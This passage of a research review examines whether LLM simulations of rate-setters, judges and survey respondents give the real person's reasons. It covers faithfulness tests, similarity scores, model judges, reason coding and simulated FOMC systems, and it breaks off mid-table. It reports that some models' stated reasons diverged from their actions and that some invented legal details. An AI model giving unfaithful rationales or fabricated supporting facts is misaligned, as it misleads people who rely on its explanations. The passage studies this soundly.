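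The models' actions almost always matched their stated decisions. When the prompt required the decision on a separate line in a fixed format, the action contradicted it in 0.7 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When software had to extract the decision from ordinary prose, the apparent rate of contradiction was 26.4 per cent for Haiku and 22.0 per cent for Gemini, but most of these contradictions were extraction errors. For example, a model might write that it could call but that raising was stronger, and the software would pick out the wrong action.

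The step from reasoning to conclusion was less reliable. In a separate run, Yufeng Wang had Haiku write down its equity, the pot odds, a rule and its decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, so the rule required a raise. Haiku called instead, and its stated reason was that the hand had only "marginal strength".

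Haiku made 653 errors that could be analysed, of which 37.8 per cent came from a bad estimate of equity, 33.4 per cent came from misapplying the rule, and the rest were close calls. In all but one of the 218 misapplications, Haiku was more cautious than the rule allowed, whereas random arithmetic mistakes would have erred in both directions. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions. DeepSeek rarely misapplied the rule, and such errors made up only 8.4 per cent of its mistakes.

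Yufeng Wang calls the rule the agent's own, but the prompt dictated it. The rule is also crude, since good players don't raise every time the odds are slightly in their favour. Haiku may have been drawing on other knowledge of poker, in which case "marginal strength" was the real reason and the rule did not affect the decision. Either way, a reader who relied on the stated rule would have predicted the wrong action.

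A simulated committee member that concludes in favour of a hold will probably vote to hold, as long as the researcher asks for the vote in a fixed format. This reliability is useful for simulating committees, but it means that checking the vote against the conclusion reveals little about the reasons. To test those, the researcher has to check whether the conclusion follows from the argument before it.

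Yufeng Wang conjectures that personas could fail in the same way: an agent might describe its persona accurately but act on a generic, cautious default. A simulated Stephen Miran, for example, might argue forcefully for a half-point cut and then settle for a quarter point. The poker results offer little evidence on this, because they measure how closely players followed the reference strategy, not how well they kept to an assigned style.

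*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), which is more directly relevant, compared how models said their personas would behave with how the models behaved when playing them. In simulations of human trust, it found systematic inconsistencies for both individuals and whole populations. Researchers could look for the same problem in a committee by recording the direction of every mismatch between argument and vote. If the mismatched votes consistently favoured holding rates, that would suggest a shared default was overriding the personas.

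### Building the reasons into the system

A model may not follow a rule it is given. In another part of the poker study, players whose prompts contained the decision rule followed it no more reliably than players whose prompts did not. A stricter approach is to build the rule into the software.

*Ornithologist* (Jones, 2025), a Reserve Bank of Australia working paper, describes a system that rates central bank text from dovish to hawkish. Jones defined 66 topics, such as wages and fiscal policy, and wrote a decision tree for each. For each paragraph, the system finds the relevant topics, and a small language model then works through the questions in each topic's tree. For one question, the model decides whether the text describes inflation as a risk, suggests that policymakers will tolerate it, or does not mention it. A formal grammar restricts the model to a list of permitted answers. Each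 path through a tree ends in an assessment that Jones wrote in advance. Users can click on a sentence to see the questions and answers behind its rating.

Ornithologist classifies text rather than simulating people, but a researcher could adapt its design. A tree for Schmid might include a question for each of his three stated reasons, such as whether the current rate is restraining the economy. If ordinary code then calculated the vote using only the answers, they would necessarily be faithful to that last step.

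The guarantee would not cover the answers themselves. The grammar limits the model to permitted answers, but the model can still choose the wrong one, or choose one because of something irrelevant in the text. In Ornithologist, the language model also combines the results from several trees into an overall rating, and that step is as opaque as any other. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that researchers must test the claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" like any other claim, and the warning applies here.

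Jones checked 100 paragraphs by hand, following the same trees. The better of two language models agreed with Jones on 65 per cent of them. There were three possible ratings, and always giving the most common one would have matched Jones on 38 per cent. Both models were very small by current standards, so a larger one would probably do better.

The design's main drawback is inflexibility. Jones had not written a topic for China, so the system asked about trade and currencies when given passages about the Chinese economy. Some questions also lacked a "none of the above" option, so the model had to choose a poor answer. These faults are easy to fix once someone notices them, but a simulated member would face new circumstances at every meeting. A tree written for Austan Goolsbee in the summer of 2025 might well have had no branch for missing data, and the simulated Goolsbee would then have had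 to give some other reason for dissenting that December.

### When faithful reasons are not the member's

These tests compare a rationale only with the model's behaviour, so a simulated member can pass all of them and still be wrong about the real member. Suppose a simulated Megan Greene votes only on the unemployment rate, and its rationales cite nothing else. Anyone who read them could predict its votes, and its NSG could reach 1. But the real Greene's main reasons in February 2026 were about future wages and prices. A decision tree for Greene would have the same limitation, since it would contain its author's theory of how she decides.

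Making a model's rationales more faithful can reduce their agreement with the reasons the real person gave. If a simulated member tends to choose whichever rate the prompt lists first, a rationale that reports this won't match anything the real member said. It would still be more useful to the researcher than a fluent paragraph about inflation, because it would reveal a defect in the simulation.

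## Measuring agreement with the reasons people stated

To check a simulated Megan Greene against the real one, a researcher needs the rationale each gives for the same vote and a score for how well the two match. The simplest scoring methods compare the wording of the texts, and more demanding ones compare the reasons one by one. Central bankers who explain the same vote tend to write alike, so the researcher needs to compare even a high score with a baseline, such as the score the model's rationale would get against another member's reasons.

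### Shared words and similar meanings

The Jaccard index divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. "Inflation is falling, so we should cut" and "Inflation is not falling, so we should not cut" recommend opposite votes but score 0.88, because they share seven of their eight distinct words. "Prices are rising too fast" and "Inflation is too high" make much the same point but score 0.13, because they share only one word out of eight.

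Embeddings cope better with synonyms. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and it comes from a model trained to give similar texts similar numbers. Researchers usually compare two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's entries. The result is 1 when the two lists are proportional and close to 0 when the texts are largely unrelated.

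Cosine similarity reduces a whole rationale to a single number, which can easily depend more on the topic than on the argument. Huw Pill's and Sarah Breeden's paragraphs from February 2026 would probably have a high cosine similarity, although the two voted differently. The similarity score that Hou and colleagues report for *FedSight AI* may have the same problem.

Similarity scores are better suited to research on imitation. In *JudgeMeNot*, Razumenko, Sturm and Grinberg (2026) used individual judges' Hebrew decisions to train models to write like each judge. Their method beat the alternatives on lexical, stylistic and semantic similarity, and they call the results "indistinguishable from the reasoning of human judges". A model could do all this and still decide a case on grounds the judge would have rejected.

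### Scores from a model judge

A language model can also compare both texts and rate how closely the reasons match. In principle, it can detect a reversed or missing argument, which a cosine score may not reflect.

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested model judges on legal reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had written about cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Three law students and three other models rated how fully each step covered the Court's own reasoning. The model judges agreed with one another more than the students did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But each model judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that model judges are consistent but cannot replace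 people.

That may understate the model judges' performance a little. The students gave mostly high ratings, so the small differences between their scores were largely noise, and even a perfect judge's scores couldn't have correlated strongly with the students' average. A standard correction for noisy ratings puts the highest possible correlation at roughly 0.5.

Other evidence from the same court is also discouraging. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found at best "fair" agreement between model judges and a legal expert on whether selected passages were enough to support an outcome. That estimate is unreliable because it was based on only 30 documents.

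### Official reasons for Romanian laws

Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, used all three kinds of score. They collected 15 Romanian law proposals, each with its official explanatory memorandum. Six language models received a description of the changes to the law, without the memorandum, and wrote the most likely official reasons. Each model did this five times per proposal, for a total of 450 texts. A model judge scored each text against the real memorandum from 1 to 5. The word-overlap score was ROUGE-1, which combines the share of the model's words found in the memorandum with the share of the memorandum's words found in the model's text.

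| Model | Judged closeness | Word overlap | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 0.428 | 0.758 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 0.412 | 0.792 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 0.435 | 0.735 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 0.332 | 0.783 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 0.328 | 0.763 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 0.317 | 0.760 |

The model judge gave the top three models almost equal scores, but cosine similarity ranked one of them first and another last. Cosine similarity also ranked Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest judged closeness, above two of the top three. Across all the texts, the correlation between cosine similarity and judged closeness was −0.04. Lucau and Voicu take this as evidence against cosine similarity. They are probably right, but nobody checked the model judge's scores against human judgments.

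The model judge had clear faults. It never gave a score below 3, and it gave Llama 3.3 70B exactly 4 for coverage of arguments 97 per cent of the time. Its closeness scores rose with the length of the text (correlation 0.56). The top three models wrote 5,500 to 8,600 characters on average and the others about 3,000. Longer texts may have covered more of the official reasons, or the model judge may have scored them higher because they were longer.

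Lucau and Voicu do not report how the generated texts score against memoranda for unrelated laws, which is the control the study most needs. Every model received instructions to cover legal, social, economic and administrative justifications, so its texts would probably resemble any Romanian memorandum to some extent. The score of 4.6 would be a strong result if the texts scored 3 against unrelated memoranda, but it would mean very little if they scored 4.4. Lucau and Voicu also report no score for a human expert attempting the same task. The sample is effectively much smaller than 450, because every text concerns one of the same 15 proposals.

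Judged closeness averaged 4.53 for the easiest proposals, which mostly put European Union directives into Romanian law or changed procedures. It was lowest, at 3.93, for a proposal to reserve money for a particular religious institution. The justification for adopting a directive is largely in the directive itself, but explaining why politicians favoured one institution takes knowledge of Romanian politics. On committee votes, models may also do best when almost any member would have given the same reasons.

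Some models also supported the right kind of argument with invented details. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4.45 for covering the official arguments but only 4.09 for getting the facts right, because it made up article numbers, gave wrong dates and referred to institutions incorrectly. A simulated central banker could give the member's real reason but support it with an invented wage figure.

### Coding reasons one by one

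A stricter method splits each rationale into separate reasons before comparing them. The researcher writes a codebook listing the kinds of reason that might bear on the decision. A coder, either a person or a model, then gives each rationale a reason code for every item, showing whether that reason supports the choice, opposes it or is absent.

Let S be the set of reasons the member stated and M the set in the model's rationale. The usual scores are

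overlap = (reasons in both S and M) / (reasons in either)

precision = (reasons in both) / (reasons in M)

recall = (reasons in both) / (reasons in S)

In an invented example, Member A votes to hold rates and states three reasons: inflation is above target, wages are growing too fast, and the current rate is hardly restraining the economy. The simulated A also votes to hold but gives five reasons: inflation is above target, wages are growing too fast, households expect high inflation, productivity is weak, and having to reverse a cut would damage the committee's credibility. The two lists share two reasons and contain six different ones in total, so the overlap is 2/6 (0.33). Precision is 2/5 (0.40), and recall is 2/3 (0.67).

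Recall alone would overstate agreement, because a rationale that listed every known argument for holding rates would have a recall of 1. Models do tend to give more reasons than people. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared models' and people's answers to an open survey question about how drone operators should handle personal data. The models' answers covered a median of four themes, and people's covered a median of one. The models' answers also resembled one another more than people's did. Although they covered more themes, only 11.1 per cent of them asked for data to be deleted, compared with 29.6 per cent of people.

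Precision can understate how well a model's reasons match a member's, because a reason counted as extra may be one the member held but left out for lack of space, as Alan Taylor may have done in February 2026.

The direction of each reason matters too. Suppose the simulated A had written that wage growth was slowing and conceded that this was an argument against holding rates. The topic would still match A's, but the argument would be the reverse. If reasons must match in both topic and direction, the lists share only one reason out of seven, and the overlap falls from 0.33 to 0.14.

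Scores also depend on how finely the codebook divides reasons. With a single code for "inflation", most members who vote to hold will match one another. Separate codes for pay settlements, firms' price plans and households' expectations would distinguish these members better, but coders would disagree more often.

None of these scores accounts for how important each reason was to the person who gave it. The simulated A would score the same whether the reason it missed was A's main one or a minor one. The simplest remedy is to have coders mark the main reason in each text, and then to report how often the main reasons match.

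### Reasons from the wrong person

An overlap of 0.33 might reflect something particular to A or only the usual arguments for holding rates. A shuffled control helps distinguish these by scoring the same rationale against reasons from a different person or decision. In the invented example, three other members also voted to hold at the same meeting.

| Member | Stated reasons for holding | Overlap with the simulated A | Precision | Recall |
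|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Inflation above target; wages growing too fast; current rate hardly restraining the economy | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| B | Inflation above target; wages growing too fast; households expect high inflation | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| C | Inflation above target; official data missing | 1/6 = 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| D | Wages growing too fast; reversing a cut would damage credibility; firms plan large price rises | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

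The simulated A's average overlap with B, C and D is 0.37, slightly higher than its overlap with the real A. Its rationale is a reasonable summary of why someone might vote to hold, but it shows no sign of A's own thinking. One vote could easily mislead, so a real test would repeat the comparison across many members and meetings.

The choice of wrong reasons determines what the control tests. Using A's reasons from another meeting tests whether the simulation responds to changing conditions. Using reasons from members who voted for a cut makes the test too easy, because they mostly argue against A's position. Reasons from members who cast the same vote as A at the same meeting are the hardest comparison and the most useful for judging whether the simulation captures a particular person.

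In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) had 86 people make 20 choices between pairs of lotteries and explain each one. A language model then checked every explanation for 47 possible reasons. The reasons depended much more on the lotteries than on the person. On average, the patterns of reasons for two people shared 57 per cent of their variance, while the patterns for two lottery problems shared only 23 per cent. Knowing which reasons a person usually gave predicted that person's choices no better than knowing the reasons people gave in general (65.1 per cent correct in both cases). Knowing which reasons people gave for a particular problem raised accuracy to 76.3 per cent.

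A model that had learned the usual reasons for each lottery would therefore score well when compared with almost any player's stated reasons. Laarits and colleagues found lasting differences between FOMC members, so central bankers probably differ from one another more than lottery players do, although they all face the same economy at any one meeting.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, used a shuffled control on a much larger scale. They compared comments by OpenAI's GPT-4 on 3,096 papers from *Nature* journals with those of the human reviewers. On average, 30.85 per cent of GPT-4's points matched those of any one reviewer. When they swapped in GPT-4's comments on a different paper from the same journal and category, the figure fell to 0.43 per cent. For a machine-learning conference, it fell from 39.23 to 3.91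 per cent. These drops show that GPT-4's comments concerned the paper in question.

Two human reviewers of the same paper overlapped by 28.58 per cent for the journals and 35.25 per cent for the conference, about as much as GPT-4 did with either of them. This was a good result for a tool meant to review papers, but a simulation of a named reviewer would have to do better, because another reviewer can reach that level without knowing anything about the person.

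GPT-4 was also more likely to raise a point if several reviewers had made it. In the journals, it raised 11.39 per cent of the points made by one reviewer and 31.67 per cent of those made by three or more. If simulated committees follow this pattern, they will be more likely to reproduce arguments that members share than ones like Goolsbee's about missing data.

### How high a score could go

Even a perfect simulation would not score 1, because people do not explain a decision in exactly the same way twice, as Greene's two accounts of the February vote showed. A member's second account therefore gives a rough ceiling. Suppose the invented A later writes to Parliament, repeats all three reasons and adds two more. The overlap between A's two accounts is 3/5, or 0.60. A researcher can then place the model's score between the shuffled score and the ceiling:

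adjusted score = (model − shuffled) / (ceiling − shuffled)

An adjusted score of 1 means that the model's reasons match the member's as closely as the member's own second account does. A score of 0 means that they match the member's reasons no better than they match colleagues' reasons. The simulated A scores about −0.1.

Researchers who simulate survey respondents already use similar benchmarks. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes an earlier project in which researchers built simulated versions of 1,052 Americans and scored the simulations' answers against how consistently each person had answered the same questions twice. The paper's own benchmark is how often other respondents gave each answer, which serves much the same purpose as a shuffled control. Neither project scored the reasons behind people's answers.

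Disagreement between coders also limits the score. If two careful people cannot agree on which reasons a paragraph contains, no model can match them both. Researchers often measure their agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance can greatly lower the score. In the human rights study by Raina and colleagues, the students agreed 97 per cent of the time on whether a step of legal reasoning was present, but kappa was only 0.14. Almost every step was present, so chance would have produced about 96 per cent agreement.

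Codebooks for committee votes will often have the opposite imbalance, because most possible reasons are absent from any one rationale. Two coders can agree on nearly every label by leaving most of them blank. Their agreement on the reasons that at least one of them found is more informative.

To check a model's coding of people's explanations, Fuławka and colleagues wrote a formal rule for each of their 47 reasons to determine which lottery it favoured. In 95 per cent of cases, the reasons the model found favoured the lottery the person had chosen. However, the model found a median of seven reasons per explanation, and the median explanation was only 27 words long. The model may have credited people with reasons they never gave, and this check would miss any that favoured the chosen lottery.

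### Reasons for buying sunscreen

*Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (Pandey and Jajoo, 2026) used coded reasons together with shuffled controls. In the study, 94 Indian women saw three sunscreen concepts, one herbal, one from a dermatologist and one expensive and Korean. They rated how likely they were to buy each product from 1 to 5 and explained why, giving 282 ratings with explanations. Language models coded each explanation for seven kinds of reason, such as price, trust in the evidence and how the product would feel in daily use. Each kind was scored +1 if it favoured buying, −1 if it counted against buying and 0 if it was absent.

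Pandey and Jajoo first tested whether people's reasons helped predict their ratings. A regression that used each woman's background, her sunscreen habits and the product's features was wrong by 0.863 points on average. Adding the women's coded reasons cut the error to 0.625. They tested the regression only on women whose data they had not used to fit it.

This result is weaker than it looks, because most of the improvement may come from knowing whether a woman liked the product, whatever her reasons were. The women wrote their reasons after choosing a rating, so someone who had just given a product 2 out of 5 would naturally list objections. In a later check, Pandey and Jajoo replaced the seven codes with a count of positive and negative points, and the error fell further, to 0.593.

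The researchers then replaced the women's reasons with model-generated ones. For 30 difficult cases, a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family predicted the woman's reasons from her background, her habits and the product description, without her rating or explanation. For all 282 ratings, Google's Gemma 4 31B wrote simulated survey answers, from which the researchers extracted reasons. One version of the Gemma test combined sceptical, balanced and enthusiastic answers, and also gave the model what the woman had written about the other two products.

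| Reasons given to the regression | Average error, 30 hard cases | Average error, all 282 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.278 | 0.625 |
| None | 1.760 | 0.918 |
| Shuffled reasons from other explanations | 1.853 | 1.001 |
| Generated by a model | 2.276 | 1.140 (single answer) or 1.013 (combined answers) |

On the hard cases, the model's reasons made predictions much worse than no reasons did, and worse than someone else's reasons or reasons for another product. The model's reasons had an average overlap of 0.203 with the woman's own and never matched her full set. Precision was 0.210 and recall was 0.625, so the model gave roughly three times as many reasons as the women did.

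Pandey and Jajoo call the main fault concept echoing, in which the model repeats the product's selling points as if they were the woman's reasons for buying it. In one case, a woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin. Her explanation counted as an objection to both the product's natural ingredients and its evidence, but a model may list natural ingredients as a reason to buy because the product description presents them that way. The scores on the hard cases show the same bias, as the model found 90.9 per cent of the women's reasons for buying but only 38.5 per cent of their objections.

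A simulated central banker could make the same mistake by presenting the conclusions of its staff briefing as the member's own reasons.

The 30 cases were chosen to be hard, so the errors there do not describe typical performance, but the average overlap across all 282 ratings was about the same, at 0.201 for Gemma's single answers and 0.219 for the combined ones. How bad these scores are is difficult to judge. Pandey and Jajoo used shuffled reasons to test predictions but give no overlap score for them. Models also did the coding, so there is no figure for agreement between human coders to use as an upper limit.

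Some of the failure may also come from missing information. Even statistical models that Pandey and Jajoo trained on the women's actual reasons predicted most kinds of reason only modestly well from background, habits and product features. No simulator could recover a woman's exact reasons if the information it had about her didn't reveal them. For such cases, Pandey and Jajoo suggest that a simulator give several possible sets of reasons with probabilities, which a researcher could score more fairly than a single guess.

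### Doctors and judges

The records of hospital tumour boards, in which specialists agree on treatment for individual cancer patients, often contain little reasoning, which limits their use for this kind of test. In *Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors*, the board's entries averaged 79 characters, while the two models' recommendations averaged 697 and 1,359. A model judge agreed fairly well with five clinicians on how closely the models' advice followed the board's decisions (a weighted kappa of 0.647), but that is probably easier to judge than whether the reasons matched.

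Agreement on treatment can be misleading. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* reports that models generally agreed with a board on 60 to 70 per cent of cases. The board chose chemotherapy in 77 of 107 cases, so recommending chemotherapy for every patient would have produced 72 per cent agreement.

Courts publish far more of their reasoning. The study by Raina and colleagues is probably the best direct comparison, because GPT-5.4 and the European Court of Human Rights explained the same freedom of expression cases. The Court cites the facts it relies on by paragraph number, so part of the comparison is easy to score. GPT-5.4 cited about 21 paragraphs per case and the Court about 13. Of the paragraphs the Court cited that were in the prompt, the model also cited 81 to 86 per cent, but it cited so many others that its F1 score, which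 combines precision and recall, was only 0.51 to 0.53.

A model's rationale could cite the same facts as the Court without making the same argument. In one case, Turkish prison authorities had withheld photocopied material from a prisoner. The Court accepted that staff could rely on officially published books but could not realistically check large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages. GPT-5.4 missed this point. The law students still gave the model's reasoning average marks of 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5 for coverage, depending on the prompt. Those marks were almost unrelated to whether the model predicted the ruling correctly (a correlation of 0.08).

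The model also had information that a real forecaster would lack, namely the Court's summary of the facts from its judgment and a list of the precedents the judgment cited. Even with this information, it predicted 77 to 82 per cent of rulings correctly, compared with 77 per cent for always predicting a violation.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) compared groups instead of individuals. They gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges and a group of law students had decided in earlier experiments. The judges, the students and GPT-4o all wrote short rationales, and the researchers recorded whether each one mentioned precedent, the statute or policy.

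| Rationale mentions | Federal judges | Law students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | 61% | 63% | 99% |
| Statute | 34% | 46% | 76% |
| Policy | 16% | 63% | 0% |

GPT-4o cited the law much more often than the judges did, partly because its rationales were longer, averaging 145 words to the judges' 93. Per word, the two cited precedent at nearly the same rate. The coding also ignores how a reason was used, so a judge who mentioned a precedent to reject it would count the same as one who followed it.

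The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which was legally irrelevant. The judges were considerably more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, but none of them mentioned sympathy. In three cases, the judge's reasoning supported the opposite ruling. GPT-4o's decisions showed no significant effect of sympathy. Posner and Saran doubt that training a model on published opinions would teach it to take sympathy into account, because judges leave sympathy out of their opinions.

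## Simulated rate-setting committees and what has been tested

At least four research teams have simulated the FOMC with language models that both argue and decide. *MiniFed* came first, in 2024. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs* (Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa, 2025) used unnamed hawks and doves instead of real members. The other two systems are *FedSight AI* and *FOMC In Silico*. All four teams compared their results with the real record, but none checked whether a simulated member gave the same reasons as the real member.

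| System | Simulated members | Meetings tested | What the researchers compared with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MiniFed* | Five named policymakers | 8, all in 2018 | Each member's vote and the committee's decision |
| Takano and colleagues | Seven unnamed agents, from strong hawk to strong dove | 60 between 2000 and 2025 | The committee's decision |
| Hou and colleagues (*FedSight AI*) | Three types of policymaker | 16 in 2023 and 2024, and 8 in 2018 | The committee's decision and the wording of its statement |
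| Kazinnik and Sinclair (*FOMC In Silico*) | Twelve named voting members | 218 from 2000 to June 2026 | The interest rate |

### MiniFed

*MiniFed* runs on GPT-4o mini. Five agents play real policymakers: the chair (Janet Yellen in January 2018 and Jerome Powell afterwards), William Dudley, Lael Brainard, Raphael Bostic and Loretta Mester. Two more play an economist and a lawyer. The researchers entered each policymaker's education and career by hand and had a language model infer personality and policy views from speeches and transcripts of earlier meetings.

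The agents read two real Fed documents before each meeting. One is the Beige Book, a public survey of business conditions in the Fed's twelve districts. The other is Tealbook A, a staff analysis that the Fed publishes after about five years. The economist agent writes three options (raise, hold or cut). Each member forms a private view, presents it to the others and speaks three more times in a debate. The lawyer then comments on the options, and the members vote.

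The simulated committee's decision matched the real one at six of the eight meetings, as did 26 of its members' 40 individual votes. This is a weak result, because anyone who had noticed the pattern in the real decisions could have predicted every vote. In 2018 the real committee alternated between holding and raising rates, and all five of these policymakers voted with it every time.

*MiniFed* also lacks rationales for the final votes, because the voting prompt tells members that they need not explain their choice. Members often changed their minds before voting. At the simulated November 2018 meeting, most of them first favoured an increase, and then all five voted to hold. The closest thing to a rationale for such a vote is the member's last speech in the debate. The researchers used the real 2018 transcripts to design the simulated meeting, but they didn't compare the simulated speeches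 with them.

GPT-4o mini's training data may also have included the outcomes. When the researchers asked it what car dealers around Cleveland had reported in the autumn of 2018, it answered correctly without being given the Beige Book. They then told it to forget the meeting, and most of its next answer was wrong. That shows only that the model followed the instruction when they asked directly. The information was still in the model and could have influenced the votes.

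### A debate among hawks and doves

Takano and colleagues give each of seven copies of GPT-4o mini a one-line description instead of a biography: one strong hawk, one moderate hawk, three neutral members, one moderate dove and one strong dove. Each copy reads a summary from the Beige Book, three months of inflation and unemployment figures, and the last two rate decisions, then predicts what the committee will do and gives a short justification. In later rounds, each copy sees the others' labels, predictions and justifications and can change its answer. The debate ends when all seven agree, or after ten rounds, when the most common answer becomes the final prediction.

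The researchers describe an agent's answer with a formula. Here θ stands for an underlying stance, such as "strongly hawkish", and the sum runs over all possible stances:

P(answer | evidence, others' answers) = Σ P(answer | θ) × P(θ | evidence, others' answers)

The formula assumes that evidence can change an agent's answer only by changing its stance. If a stance is a lasting outlook, this is not true of real policymakers. A member can vote to hold in June and to raise in September because energy prices have jumped, without becoming more hawkish. Takano and colleagues test whether the labels and the debate make the predictions more accurate, but they do not test this assumption.

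The test used 60 Fed meetings and left out long runs of identical decisions, which made the task harder. The system predicted 31 decisions correctly, compared with 30 for always predicting a hold. It did better on the F1 score averaged over the three possible decisions, with 0.476 compared with about 0.22 for always predicting a hold. It never predicted a cut when the Fed raised rates, or a rise when the Fed cut them.

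The debate raised the F1 score from 0.415 to 0.476. Agents changed 96 of their 420 individual answers, 79 of them to a hold, and the total number of holds rose from 234 to 296. These counts, reported by Takano and colleagues, contradict their conclusion that the debate lessened the agents' bias towards predicting a hold.

The agents may have changed their answers because of the arguments or because they saw what most of the others had said. The researchers did not run the test needed to tell these apart, which would show agents the others' predictions without the justifications. The justifications also explain a forecast of what the committee will do, which is different from a member's reasons for a vote. For example, "the Fed has signalled a pause" is a reasonable basis for predicting a pause, but hardly an economic reason to vote for one.

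### FedSight AI

For *FedSight AI*, Hou and colleagues grouped past FOMC participants by traits such as hawkishness, political party, years on the committee, and whether they focused on jobs or inflation. This produced three types they call regional pragmatists, academic balancers and central policymakers, each played by one GPT-4o agent. An analyst agent calculates the odds of a rate change from market prices, and an economist agent writes three options. The three member agents then study economic data, the Beige Book and policymakers' published rate projections, discuss the options and vote. Finally, the system writes the committee's statement.

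The best version, which makes agents reason in steps of at most 30 words, predicted the decision correctly at 15 of 16 meetings. At the other meeting, it got the direction right but the size wrong by a quarter of a percentage point. The basic version was right at 14 meetings, and repeating the direction of the previous decision would have been right at 12. The agents also saw the market's odds, and Hou and colleagues do not report how accurate those odds would have been alone.

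In another version, the agents practised on earlier meetings, such as March 2022. They voted, explained their votes, learned what the committee had decided, and looked for gaps in their reasoning. This did not improve the system's accuracy. The agents also got no feedback on their reasons when they reached the right decision, so the practice could not correct an agent that was right for the wrong reasons.

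Hou and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each generated statement and the real one. The average scores for the three versions ranged from 72.7 to 74.6 per cent. The researchers call these scores high and treat them as evidence that the system's output is interpretable. However, a cosine of 0.74 does not mean that 74 per cent of the content matches, and the score is hard to interpret without another to compare it with.

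The most useful comparison would be with the committee's previous statement. The FOMC usually drafts a new statement by editing the last one, so much of the text carries over even when the decision changes. If the previous statement scored 90 per cent, a program that copied it would beat *FedSight AI* without any reasoning. Statements from more distant meetings would show how much of the score comes from the committee's standard vocabulary. If those scored 73 per cent, the generated statements would contain almost nothing specific to the meeting, but if they scored 40 per cent, *FedSight AI*'s 74 would be impressive. Hou and colleagues report neither comparison.

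They could test this with the 16 generated and 16 real statements they already have, by checking how often a generated statement is closest to the real one from the same meeting. Even a perfect result would concern only the committee's collective explanation. Individual stated reasons can't be compared because no real person corresponds to an "academic balancer".

### How FOMC In Silico works

Kazinnik and Sinclair published their first version in September 2025 and have since redesigned it substantially. In the July 2026 version, GPT-4o plays all twelve voting members. Their personas include biographies and speeches, and the members also see figures on growth, prices, jobs and financial markets. For past meetings, they see the figures available at the time, before later revisions. Another model classifies each member's recent speeches as hawkish, dovish or data-dependent, and the latest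 speeches count most. In Kazinnik and Sinclair's March 2026 slides, the most recent speech had a weight of 2.5 and the one before it 1.3.

The live version also writes its own Beige Book, using twelve research agents that search the web for news about each Fed district. These reports can introduce errors into a member's reasons. In the published sample, the Dallas report was produced in July 2025 but describes business in March. It also includes a planned steel plant in Ascension Parish, which is in southern Louisiana and belongs to the Atlanta district. A simulated president of the Dallas Fed could mistakenly cite the plant as local evidence.

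The meeting then proceeds in six steps:

1. Each member privately recommends an interest rate and reports a confidence level.
2. The chair describes the main problem facing the committee without naming a preferred rate.
3. Members discuss the economy, with junior members first, and do not mention rates. The chair sums up.
4. In a second round, members say which rate they favour.
5. The chair proposes a rate. Members say whether they support it, are uncomfortable with it or intend to dissent, and the chair may revise it.
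6. Members vote. The proposal passes if fewer than half dissent. If a majority dissents, the committee adopts the median of the members' preferred rates.

The software represents each member's view as a normal distribution, or bell curve, with its centre μ at the preferred rate. The width σ comes from the member's reported confidence c:

σ = 25 × (1 − c) / c basis points

A member who is 50 per cent confident has a σ of 25 basis points, and one who is 85 per cent confident has a σ of about 4. When a member hears an argument, the software treats it as a noisy signal of the right rate and combines it with the member's existing view. If the signal points to the rate s and has noise τ, the standard formula for doing this is

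new μ = μ + (s − μ) × σ² / (σ² + τ²)

Suppose two members favour 3.62 per cent and hear an argument that points to 3.88 per cent, with a noise of 25 basis points (an invented figure). The member who is 50 per cent confident moves up by 13 basis points, and the one who is 85 per cent confident moves up by less than 1 basis point. In the simulated meeting of April 2026, every member's average confidence was between 80 and 85 per cent, so with this much noise they would hardly have moved.

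This formula does not include the content of an argument. A warning about wages and a warning about credibility have the same effect if they imply the same rate with the same noise. Content can still matter because the language model also receives the earlier speeches before it writes a member's next one. Kazinnik and Sinclair do not explain how a first-round speech, which names no rate, becomes a value of s.

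Kazinnik and Sinclair's earlier draft, from October 2025, left even less room for persuasion. It included an optional stage before the meeting in which a formula moved every member towards the committee's average, so members could agree afterwards without having persuaded one another. In the July version, members change their positions only in response to what they hear.

### The backtest

In the backtest, Kazinnik and Sinclair reset the simulation before every meeting with the real interest rate, member list and latest committee statement, so an error at one meeting could not affect the next.

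| Method | Average error, all 218 meetings | Direction right, all meetings | Direction right, 74 meetings with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
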